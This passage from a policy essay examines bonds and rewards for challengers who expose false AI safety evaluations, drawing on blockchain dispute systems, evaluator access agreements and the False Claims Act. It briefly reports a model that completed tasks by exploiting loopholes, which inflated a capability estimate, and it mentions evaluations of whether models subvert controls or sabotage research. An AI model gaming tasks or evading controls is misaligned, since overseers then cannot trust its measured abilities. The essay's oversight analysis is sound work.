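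where C is the cost of running the model, R the fee, S the penalty, and r the share of servers that might be in league with the cheat. The required chance is small because Zhang and Wang assume that a cheat gains no more than the fee. A false safety verdict could be worth much more. They also fix the randomness in the model so that honest answers always match, and assume that wrong ones never do. Two AI evaluators could easily make the same mistake, for example by using the same contaminated benchmark.

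*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) drops planted errors altogether. Instead, several solvers answer every task without seeing one another's results, and a dispute starts if they disagree. For AI evaluations, that would mean paying for two or three complete tests each time.

A second evaluator on a flat fee can also save $40,000 by approving everything unread. Planted errors work well here because the organizers can put them in the evaluator's copy before publication, so the public never sees the false verdicts. If the organizers altered half the copies and charged the evaluator $80,000 for each alteration it missed, approving them unread would cost $40,000 on average, as much as doing the work. Somebody trustworthy would still have to choose the sample and keep the alterations secret, and the arrangement excludes outsiders who might try a method neither evaluator had thought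 of.

### Checkers who need no reward

Rollups have worked so far without paying for checks, which Li attributes to altruism. Ethereum's designers removed a planned reward for reporting validators who break the rules, and the documentation for one Ethereum program calls running the detection software "an altruistic action". TrueBit's designers thought it unrealistic to expect altruism in a large public system. The forum post *Optimistic Rollup is not secure enough than you think* argues that altruism may be enough for small rollups but that larger ones need explicit incentives. Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki, in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, extend the theory to groups with altruistic, self-interested and malicious members.

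Self-interest can also lead people to check results without a reward. Arbitrum regards everyone with money on its network as a natural defender, and by default every computer running its software checks results as it runs. Landis points out that frequent traders want to run such a computer anyway for the data. Using an AI model doesn't provide a similar check, because a company can use one for a year without learning how often it refuses dangerous requests.

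Some users of an AI attestation have enough at stake to pay for a check. An insurer that would lose $2 million on a false pass should spend $40,000 on checking if it thinks the chance of a false pass is above 2%. In Li's model, a challenger who would personally lose $300,000 from an uncaught lie brings the lying rate down from 8% to 5%. But users tend to wait for one another to check. *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* (2025) gives a formula for how often people inspect a claim when findings spread automatically. Under that formula, if two users would each check half the time alone, each checks only a third of the time when they share all their findings, and the chance that at least one checks falls from 75% to 56%.

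Rival developers have the skill and money to check a verdict, and a commercial reason to embarrass a competitor. OpenZeppelin had a similar motive when it found faults in EVMBench while building its own security tools. But rivals may hold back if they expect to be challenged in return, and their findings need careful checking. Academics can build a career on showing that a well-known result is wrong, though few papers go from idea to publication in 60 days. Journalists want a story, so they will probably look at famous models and alarming claims and ignore routine attestations. None of these people has to be reliable individually. If there were a 23% chance that one of them would expose a given false pass in time, a $1 million bond would deter a lie worth $300,000, even with no reward for the challenger.

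### How far AI agents could lower the cost

In its summary of results, Mamageishvili and Felten's *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators* lists cheaper checking first among the ways to make a system safer. AI agents could already do much of the work in the running example, such as writing test requests, running them and grading the answers. An AI-assisted review exposed the errors in FrontierMath. If agents cut the cost of a check from $40,000 to $4,000, a lone challenger would break even at an error rate of 0.8%. Planting errors in one attestation in a hundred would then keep checking worthwhile, at a cost of $5,000 per attestation.

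Arguing the dispute would probably remain expensive, but a challenger pays for it only after finding an error. Suppose the dispute accounts for $15,000 of the $40,000, and agents cut the other $25,000 to $2,500. The break-even error rate is then about 0.5%. But challengers would still need access to the model and logs.

Cheap agents would also help evaluators find their own mistakes before signing, leaving fewer for challengers. If most challengers used the same few AI models, they would tend to miss the same errors, so a hundred checks might catch few more errors than one.

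## Who decides that an evaluation was wrong, and what they may see

Even if checking is cheap, a challenger earns nothing until an adjudicator rules that the attestation was wrong. Ethereum can settle a rollup dispute by running one step of the disputed computation. But AI evaluations involve several kinds of claim, and no single adjudicator can handle them all. The times below are rough estimates for a dispute like the one in the running example.

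| Adjudicator | What it can settle | Likely time | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic re-run | Whether a fixed program gives the recorded result | Hours | Computing |
| Second evaluator | A failure rate or ability under stated conditions | Weeks | A new test |
| Expert panel | Whether answers, prompts and methods fit the attestation's wording | Weeks to months | Experts' time |
| Arbitrator or court | Contract terms, fraud, carelessness, withheld evidence | A year or more | Lawyers and expert witnesses |
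| Vote by people with money staked | Questions that voters can answer from public evidence | Days | Payments to voters |

### Running the test again

An automatic re-run can settle whether a script gave a particular score if the same inputs always produce the same answers. But a model can answer the same prompt differently on different machines, even with the deliberate randomness turned off.

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer that keeps only three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model adds up a huge number of products to choose each word, and graphics chips split these sums among many small processors. The split, and therefore the order of addition, depends on the chip and on how many users'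 requests it is handling at once. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two words have almost equal scores, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times with randomness off and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". After He rewrote the software so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the order in which it added numbers, all 1,000 responses matched.

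Gensyn, a company that builds a network for machine-learning work, has made a reproducible runtime that adds numbers in a fixed order, so that different types of graphics chip produce exactly the same result, though more slowly. In *Verde* (2025), Arasu Arun and colleagues at Gensyn use this runtime to settle disputes between companies that run the same machine-learning job. As with a rollup, the referee narrows the dispute to the first operation that gave different results and repeats only that one, and at least one of the companies has to be honest.

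Gensyn's Judge, released in 2025, uses the same runtime for evaluation. An agreed AI model grades the answers, and anyone with the same model and inputs can repeat the grading and dispute the result. This proves that the agreed model gave a particular grade, but the grade may still be wrong.

A re-run also requires the model itself. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Leading developers guard their weights closely, so they would usually have to run the program themselves or let someone else run it on their premises.

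### Asking a second evaluator

A second evaluator can settle a statistical claim by drawing new prompts and repeating the test, as in the confirmatory run of 3,000 prompts. The repeat test means little unless it is run under the same conditions as the first. OpenAI warns that the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and retries, can determine whether an ability appears. Its GPT-5.5 did better on simulated computer networks when the harness kept condensed versions of the earlier parts of a long task in memory.

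Evaluators can disagree even about the same data. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting loopholes, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. An adjudicator has to know which figure the attestation refers to.

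When outsiders evaluate its models' abilities, OpenAI asks them to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its coding tool. A bonded scheme could similarly require every attestation to include a run on a standard harness, so that a second evaluator would have at least one figure to reproduce exactly.

A second evaluation takes weeks and can cost as much as the first. The second evaluator may also hope to work for the same developer.

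### Panels, arbitrators and courts

A panel of experts can decide whether a test ran under the stated conditions and settle questions of interpretation, such as what counts as a refusal. Three experts working for two weeks at $2,000 a day each would cost $60,000, more than the challenger spends on the whole dispute.

Panels are less reliable on broad judgments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, reports that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A panel that had to decide whether a risk was "low" would mostly be relying on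 its members' opinions, so the rules should send it narrower questions of fact.

Finding independent panelists would be difficult. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and METR also has a team at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. These ties don't make the organizations dishonest, but a challenger might reasonably object to a panel drawn from them. Each side should at least be able to reject some of the proposed panelists.

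Arbitrators and courts are better suited to questions of conduct, such as whether an evaluator lied or broke its contract. In a 2017 report for the American Arbitration Association, the consultancy Micronomics found that cases took an average of 11.6 months to reach an award in arbitration and 24.2 months to reach trial in federal court. Both are far too slow for a developer that releases models weeks apart. Unlike the other adjudicators, a court can order a developer to hand over evidence even if the developer is not a party to the case. But judges seldom know much about AI testing and rely on experts hired by each side, which helps whichever side can spend more. Arbitration is usually private, which protects confidential evidence, but the public may never learn that an attestation was false unless the rules require the arbitrator to publish the result.

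### Votes by people with money staked

UMA, a blockchain service, is a closer parallel than a rollup because it settles disputed claims written in ordinary language. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, has used it to decide who won. Under the usual rules in 2024 and 2025, someone proposed an answer and posted a bond, typically $750. The answer became final unless somebody disputed it within two hours. A first dispute restarted the process, and a second sent the question to a vote of people who had staked UMA's digital token. Voting took about two days. Voters in the minority lost a small part of their stake, so each had a reason to predict the majority's answer as well as to find the true one.

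Simple questions rarely need a vote, but several ambiguous ones have caused trouble. In June 2024 UMA's voters decided that Donald Trump's son Barron had not been involved in the cryptocurrency DJT. Polymarket disagreed and compensated people who had bet that he had been.

In March 2025 voters settled a Polymarket market worth about $7 million by ruling that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. The two governments did not sign one until April 30. One crypto researcher estimated that a single holder had used three accounts to cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote. Polymarket said the result went against its users' expectations, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a market failure.

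A larger dispute that summer was about the meaning of "suit". People had traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear one before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organizations called a suit. UMA's voters ruled in July that he had not worn one. Better evidence would not have settled the dispute, because everyone could already see the photographs. The market's question needed to define "suit", just as an attestation needs to define "refusal".

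In August 2025, UMA's token holders restricted the right to propose answers on Polymarket to 37 approved accounts in order to reduce careless proposals. They kept the final vote. A similar vote on disputed AI evaluations would be quick and cheap, but most voters could not judge a dispute about biology or see confidential logs. Voters may also hold bets on the outcome, and someone could bribe them.

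### What a challenger can see

A challenger outside the company usually has access only to the public product. That is enough in the running example, because the attestation covers a released model with its filters on. Public access doesn't help if the evaluator tested an unreleased model, removed the filters, or relied on records of the model's behavior inside the company. Some test material is also too dangerous to publish, such as detailed questions about making a pathogen.

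Developers have begun to give selected evaluators more access. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The program OpenAI announced in November is more limited, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

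The published terms differ by evaluator. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of unpaid work, starting in early December, on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behavior. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing and decides on requests for further access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and METR sets its own priorities within it.

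The right to publish is also limited:

- At Anthropic, METR's six embedded staff may publish what they find without a veto. The company can redact material in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them, as EconoTimes reports.
- Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, Mowshowitz writes.
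- Transluce must show OpenAI its report before publication, and OpenAI may request redactions. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
- OpenAI can also ask for time. Its September principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for disclosure periods before publication.

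All three evaluators can tell readers how these limits affected their conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR then published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers learned that METR's conclusions rested on hidden evidence, but an outside challenger could not test those conclusions.

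Evaluators and developers are already disputing access. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. Under Transluce's agreement, disputes about access go to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. A bonded scheme would need someone outside the company to settle these disputes.

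### Ways to open private evidence

The simplest option is to put the logs in escrow. When the evaluator signs, it gives a neutral custodian an encrypted copy of the prompts, answers, grades and settings, and publishes a fingerprint of the file. If someone files a dispute, the custodian releases the file to the adjudicator. The fingerprint shows that nobody changed the file after signing, but it can't show that the logs were complete or genuine to begin with. Escrow also does little to help a challenger who needs to see the logs to find an error.

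Vetted challengers could read the file before submitting a dispute. They would sign confidentiality agreements and work on secure computers. METR (2026) sorts its own information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organization. Developers still have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

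Every check on challengers reduces the number who can take part, and a developer that chose its own challengers could exclude the most capable ones. An independent body should therefore do the vetting. It could also appoint a reader to judge whether a developer's redactions are justified. METR (2026) played a similar role when Anthropic gave it the unredacted version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for them.

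Secure hardware can certify that a test ran as described without revealing the model or the questions. A protected chip loads the test program and the model, takes a fingerprint of each, runs the test and signs the result with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with those in the attestation. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype in *Attestable Audits* (2025). A badly designed test would still get a certificate, because the certificate shows only which program ran. The chip would also probably sit in the developer's own data center, giving the developer physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers used such access and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, in an attack called TEE.fail.

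Even a challenger who uses only the public product needs legal protection. Someone who sends 1,000 dangerous requests to test a refusal rate looks much like a criminal, and the developer may close the account or sue. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice's policy has been not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer-crime law, but developers can still sue them or close their accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A bonded scheme could require this promise from any developer whose model it covers.

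Publication delays are easier to accommodate. Suppose a challenger finds an error on day 55 and the developer wants 30 days to fix the model before anyone publicly describes the weakness. The challenger could meet the deadline by filing the evidence under seal that day, and the adjudicator could publish the ruling after the repair.

### What a wrong ruling costs

An adjudicator can reject a valid challenge or uphold an invalid one. In the running example, a challenger whose valid challenge fails loses $50,000 instead of gaining $460,000. If the adjudicator rejects a share m of valid challenges, a lone challenger who disputes only false attestations breaks even when

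q × ((1 − m) × αB − m × s) = c

Mistaken rulings also benefit an evaluator who lies, because the evaluator may keep the bond even after a challenger catches the lie. Challengers then have to check more often to deter a lie worth $300,000.

| Valid challenges rejected | Error rate at which checking breaks even | Share of attestations challengers must check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 23% |
| 20% | 10% | 29% |
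| 50% | 16% | 46% |

When the adjudicator upholds an invalid challenge, an honest evaluator loses $1 million and the $60,000 it spent on its defense. This also weakens the reason to be honest, since an evaluator that may lose its bond either way has less to gain from telling the truth. Let w be the chance that an honest evaluator wrongly loses the bond. Ignoring the cost of defense, honesty pays when

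p ≥ (G + wB) / (G + B)

where p is the chance that a liar loses the bond. If w is 5%, the required detection rate rises from 23% to 27%. If the adjudicator also rejects a fifth of valid challenges, challengers have to check about 34% of attestations.

The adjudicator's mistakes also attract bad challenges. If the adjudicator upheld more than about 2% of groundless disputes, filing them without checking the evaluation would be profitable, even against an evaluator that never erred.

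An appeal to a second, more expensive adjudicator would correct some of these errors. The rules could also allow a ruling of "not proven", which would return both the bond and the deposit when the evidence is too weak to decide. But a developer that had posted a bond could then protect it by withholding the logs. In that case the adjudicator should assume the missing evidence supports the challenger. The evaluator may not control the developer's records, so if it has cooperated fully, it should get its own bond back, but the scheme should still withdraw the attestation.

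## What the False Claims Act shows about paying people to expose false statements

The United States has paid private people to expose false statements since the Civil War, when Congress passed the False Claims Act to stop suppliers from cheating the army. Anyone who learns that a company has lied to get federal money can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit and the person who brings it a relator. Congress strengthened the rewards in 1986, and settlements and judgments since then total more than $85 billion, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

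Nobody posts a bond under the False Claims Act, and defendants pay only after settling or losing in court. The act's record is therefore evidence about rewarding challengers, but it provides little evidence about setting money aside in advance.

### How a suit runs

A relator has to hire a lawyer, because courts don't let relators represent themselves. The lawyer files the complaint under seal, so only the government sees it. The government then has 60 days to investigate and decide whether to join the case, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026). A court can extend the seal for good cause, and extensions often last years. If the government joins, it takes charge of the case. If it declines, the relator may continue the case alone.

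To win, the relator's side must show that the defendant more likely than not knowingly made a false claim. A defendant who loses owes up to three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator is entitled to 15% to 25% of the recovery if the government joined the case and 25% to 30% if it did not (Leder-Luis 2023, *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*). If false bills cost the government $10 million, triple damages come to $30 million. The relator's share of that would be $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government joined, or $7.5 million to $9 million if the relator won alone.

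Triple damages tie the penalty to the amount a company collects by lying. A company that collects $10 million this way and pays back $30 million if caught breaks even when a third of such lies are exposed. If it can settle for double damages, it breaks even when half are exposed. Even so, Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, attribute healthcare fraud partly to expected penalties that are too low. An AI scheme could not easily copy the tripling rule, because no document records what a developer gains from a false pass the way an invoice records the value of a false claim. Someone would have to estimate that gain before setting the bond.

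A relator's decision to sue resembles a challenger's decision to check. In Leder-Luis's model, relators weigh their share of the likely recovery against the cost of the suit. They earn nothing for the other frauds that their suit deters, so they may bring too few suits. They also don't bear the costs to the courts, the government and the defendant, so they may bring too many. The running example would have both problems. The $500,000 reward doesn't depend on how many other evaluators become more careful after a successful challenge, and an unsuccessful challenger doesn't pay the $60,000 that the evaluator spends on its defense.

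### Rules that filter suits and prevent abuse

Over many years, Congress and the courts have made rules in response to how people misuse these rewards. Six of those rules could have counterparts in a bonded evaluation.

| Rule | Under the act | In an AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| First to file | Once a relator has sued, only the government may bring a related suit on the same facts | Pay only the first valid challenge |
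| Public disclosure | A court normally dismisses a suit if federal reports, federal hearings or the news media have already disclosed substantially the same facts, unless the relator was an original source | Pay nothing for an error that someone else has already published |
| Fees | If the government declined and the relator loses, a court can make the relator pay the defendant's lawyers, but only if the suit was clearly frivolous, vexatious or meant to harass | Take the deposit only for bad-faith challenges |
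| Power to dismiss | The government can end a suit over the relator's objection | Let a public body stop a challenge |
| Consent to settlement | A relator cannot drop a suit unless the court and the Attorney General consent in writing | Require the adjudicator's approval before a challenger withdraws |
| Reduced share | A court can cut the award of a relator who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted for a part in it gets nothing | Pay nothing to anyone who helped create the error |

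The first-to-file rule encourages an insider to report a fraud before a colleague does. But a second relator cannot take over the first relator's case, as Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions on FCA* (2026) notes. An AI scheme that let other challengers step in, as Arbitrum does, could instead reward whoever first filed sufficient evidence.

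The public disclosure rule also needs adapting. A challenger who recalculates an evaluator's score from published answers uses only public material but may still be the first to notice the mistake. The scheme should exclude errors that are already public but pay for new findings from public data.

The fee rule is more lenient than the deposit in the running example. A relator who sues in good faith and loses has to cover only the cost of the suit, though that cost is also meant to discourage weak claims. The AI challenger would lose $10,000 after any failed dispute, even a reasonable one.

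### When the government ends a suit

The government's power to dismiss suits mattered in a recent case about a clinical trial. In September 2020 Ventavia, which ran three of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. During her roughly two weeks there, she told her supervisors about departures from the trial's protocol and recommended pausing enrollment. Ventavia fired her on the day she took her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), saying she was not a "good fit".

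Jackson sued Pfizer, Ventavia and another contractor in January 2021. She alleged that Pfizer had submitted fabricated or manipulated data and left out serious adverse events, and that the government would not otherwise have authorized the vaccine or bought doses. The government declined to join, and she continued alone. The district court dismissed the case but let her file a revised complaint. The government then intervened to seek dismissal, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy, and would burden the FDA and other agencies with demands for evidence.

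The appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, nearly six years after Jackson first sued. Willett wrote that relators litigate for the government, but the claims "remain the Government's to control". The court also upheld the dismissal of her separate claim that Ventavia had illegally retaliated against her. No trial tested her allegations about the data, so the case does not show whether they were true.

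The government may have been right to stop the suit, but it had a conflict of interest because it had authorized and bought the product whose test was in dispute. A regulator that had approved an AI model, or an agency that used it, could face the same conflict if someone challenged the model's evaluation. In an AI scheme, the power to dismiss challenges should therefore belong to a body that hasn't relied on the attestation, and that body should have to publish its reasons.

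### What the suits recover

Settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, more than in any earlier year. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that. Relators filed 1,297 new suits, breaking the previous year's record of 980, and the government opened 401 investigations itself. More than $5.7 billion of the total came from healthcare cases.

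Relators received only about $330 million, or 6% of qui tam recoveries, even though their share is usually between 15% and 30%. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by the pro-whistleblower TAF Coalition, attributes the low share to large judgments that are on appeal and have not been paid. But excluding the two largest judgments raises the share only to about 10%. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest-Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) suggests other reasons. The Justice Department may still be disputing some relators' awards, and some settlements covered far more than the relator had alleged. Ten cases supplied more than half of the year's recoveries, so low percentage awards in a few of them could also have reduced the overall share.

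A relator's prospects depend heavily on whether the Justice Department joins the suit. Lawyers often quote rough estimates that it joins between a fifth and a quarter of suits, and that about 90% of those recover money, compared with about 10% of the suits it declines.

| | Government joined | Government declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rough chance that a suit recovers money | 90% | 10% |
| Relator's share | 15–25% | 25–30% |
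| Qui tam settlements and judgments, fiscal 2025 | $3.05 billion | $2.29 billion |
| The same, without the two largest judgments on appeal | $3.05 billion | About $400 million |

Suppose a suit could recover $10 million. At these rates, a relator with a 20% share of a joined case would receive $1.8 million on average, while one with a 30% share of a declined case would receive $300,000. The larger share offsets little of the lower chance of success. Joined cases succeed more often partly because the government picks the stronger ones, and partly because it brings investigators, lawyers and legal powers that a relator lacks. The success rates alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

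The $2.29 billion from declined cases was almost twice the previous record of $1.2 billion, set in 2022. But $1.6 billion of it came from one judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, and $290 million from another against the pharmacy business CVS Caremark. Both judgments are on appeal. The 2022 record also depended heavily on one case, the drug company Biogen's $900 million settlement.

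The Janssen judgment is also unusual in how far it exceeds the government's loss. A jury found the company responsible for nearly 160,000 false claims through its unlawful promotion of two HIV drugs. The judge ordered $360 million in triple damages and $1.28 billion in penalties, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The government's actual loss was therefore about $120 million, and the company owes nearly 14 times that, mostly because the judge imposed a penalty of about $8,000 for each claim. Janssen argues that the penalties are excessive. The Justice Department has itself told the appeals court that the trial judge made several errors, according to a case summary in Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*.

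A bonded scheme avoids such surprises because the evaluator knows its maximum loss when it signs. If the scheme instead charged a penalty for each customer who relied on a false attestation, one mistake about a popular model could bankrupt the evaluator.

Large recoveries are weak evidence of how much fraud goes uncaught. TAF Coalition calculates that qui tam recoveries in 2025 equaled about 0.076% of federal spending that year, but nobody knows the total amount of fraud. Recoveries could rise because relators catch a larger share of fraud or because there is more fraud to catch. The detection rate is as hard to measure for fraud as it would be for AI evaluations.

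### Whether the suits deter fraud

Leder-Luis studied deterrence by measuring how spending changed after whistleblowers sued. He used claims from 1999 to 2016 from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and the disabled. He grouped dozens of lawsuits against hundreds of defendants into four case studies, each covering similar allegations.

Spending on a disputed treatment may fall after a lawsuit because doctors were already abandoning it, so Leder-Luis had to estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suit. He used synthetic controls, a method that combines spending on other kinds of care, unaffected by the suit, into a mixture that closely tracked the disputed spending beforehand. The gap between the two after the suit measures its effect. Because fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, he also let the mixture include treatments that had grown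 similarly at other times, shifting their dates to line up. He subtracted any increase in spending on substitute treatments from the estimated savings, since a hospital that stops one kind of billing may replace it with another.

The four groups of suits produced $1.9 billion in settlements and saved Medicare an estimated $18.9 billion over the five years after filing. The savings estimate doesn't include any effect on other kinds of fraud. In 2018, whistleblower suits of every type cost federal agencies and courts less than $108.5 million and recovered $2.1 billion. In a separate analysis of one spinal procedure, Leder-Luis found no evidence that the suits had harmed patients.

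One of the four case studies accounts for $17.46 billion of the savings and the other three together for about $1.4 billion, so the overall return of about ten dollars for each dollar of settlements depends mostly on one case. Leder-Luis reports that returns varied widely among the four and averaged 6.8 times the settlement. He chose some of the largest successful cases and took the rest of the enforcement system as given. The study is good evidence that a successful suit can save much more than it recovers, but it can't show what an average suit achieves or how much fraud there would be without the act.

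The savings also came from a kind of deterrence that may not carry over to AI evaluations. After a suit over one billing practice, every hospital using that practice could see that it was now risky. A successful challenge to an AI evaluation would warn other evaluators as clearly only if they were making the same mistake.

### Specialists, repeat relators and data miners

Critics of the act complain that "professional" relators file one suit after another, that a growing number of law firms specialize in these cases, and that the result is a gold rush of opportunistic claims. Engstrom (2014), in *Private Enforcement's Pathways*, tested this complaint on about 6,000 suits filed since 1986 and rejected the claim that the growth in suits was an inefficient gold rush. But his data support another worry, that profit-seeking enforcers will keep pushing at the limits of the law. They look for ambiguous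 regulations and bring industry-wide suits that a public prosecutor would have turned down.

An AI scheme would probably need specialists, since they can build testing tools once and use them in many challenges. But specialists would also have a reason to look for ambiguous wording. Suppose twenty evaluators sign the same standard statement about refusals, which doesn't specify how to count partial answers. A challenger could dispute all twenty at once and, if the adjudicator preferred the stricter reading, collect $10 million without finding any careless tests. The rules could prevent this by applying a new interpretation only to attestations signed after the ruling.

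Traditional relators are mostly insiders. Engstrom notes that when Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $2.2 billion in 2013, former employees shared $168 million. Some newer relators are outsiders who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. According to TAF Coalition, the Justice Department appears to believe that these "data miners" explain the growth in suits, and it has invited more of them. Almost all the growth came from cases outside healthcare and defense.

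Morgan Lewis, which counts 798 new suits in that category, offers a partly different explanation. It thinks government appeals for whistleblowers on cybersecurity, customs duties and diversity programs may have encouraged some of them, and it suspects that many concern pandemic loans to small businesses. Many of the complaints are still under seal, so outsiders can't yet tell what share came from data miners or how well those suits will do. Their results will matter because data miners are much more like AI challengers than former employees are. Data miners and AI challengers both start without inside knowledge and rely on inexpensive automated checks.

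### False statements about cybersecurity

Cybersecurity suits are the cases under the act most similar to one over a false AI safety attestation. Federal contractors often have to state that their computer systems meet a list of security requirements. The government can't inspect every system, so it relies on these statements much as a customer relies on an AI evaluation.

MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle one such case. Contractors score themselves against a federal standard, on a scale from −203 to 110. In January 2021 the company reported a score of 104. A consultant it had hired told it in July 2022 that the true score was −142, but the company didn't correct its report until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The relator received $851,000.

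The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech, a public university, had reported a cybersecurity score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist, while a laboratory working on defense contracts ran without required antivirus software. The university's research arm settled for $875,000 in 2025. The two relators, who had worked on the university's cybersecurity team, shared about $201,000. The alleged misstatement resembles testing one version of an AI model, or one set of safeguards, and reporting the results as if they applied to another.

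In the third case, the government declined to join. Brian Markus, a former cybersecurity director at the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne, alleged that the company had misled federal agencies about how fully it complied with their security rules. He took the case to trial in 2022, and the company settled on the second day for $9 million. Markus received $2.61 million.

These cases suggest that people can successfully dispute technical safety statements when the statements are specific. Each contractor had to meet a written list of requirements, and the MORSECORP and Georgia Tech cases also involved a numerical score. Relators didn't have to wait for a hacker to exploit a weakness. The rewards were also large. The Justice Department reached nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025 totaling over $52 million, the largest of which was $11.2 million. At the usual rates, a relator's share of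 the average settlement would be about $870,000 to $1.7 million, more than the $500,000 in the running example.

But all three relators' cases concerned statements that an organization had made about itself, which are closer to a developer's own safety claims than to an outside evaluator's verdict. In the MORSECORP case, the outside consultant got the score right. Because the cases settled, no judge or jury had to decide the hardest question, which is how bad a security failure must be before the statement counts as false.

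The act could also apply directly to some AI evaluations. If a developer knowingly used a false safety report to win a federal contract, an employee who knew about it could sue, provided the report mattered to the government's decision to pay. Morgan Lewis expects AI to feature in cases under the act in the coming years, particularly in healthcare.

### The constitutional challenge

Companies facing qui tam suits have argued that Article II of the US Constitution bars private people from enforcing the government's rights. Article II gives executive power to the president, requires the president to "take care" that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets out how the government appoints its officers. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2023 that there are "substantial arguments" that qui tam suits are inconsistent with Article II, and two other justices agreed that the Supreme Court should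 consider the question.

In 2024 a federal judge in Florida became the first since those opinions to accept the argument. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, had accused her employer and related companies of submitting false diagnosis codes to Medicare. The judge dismissed her suit, ruling that a relator acts as a federal officer without being properly appointed. Most other trial courts have rejected the constitutional argument, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026).

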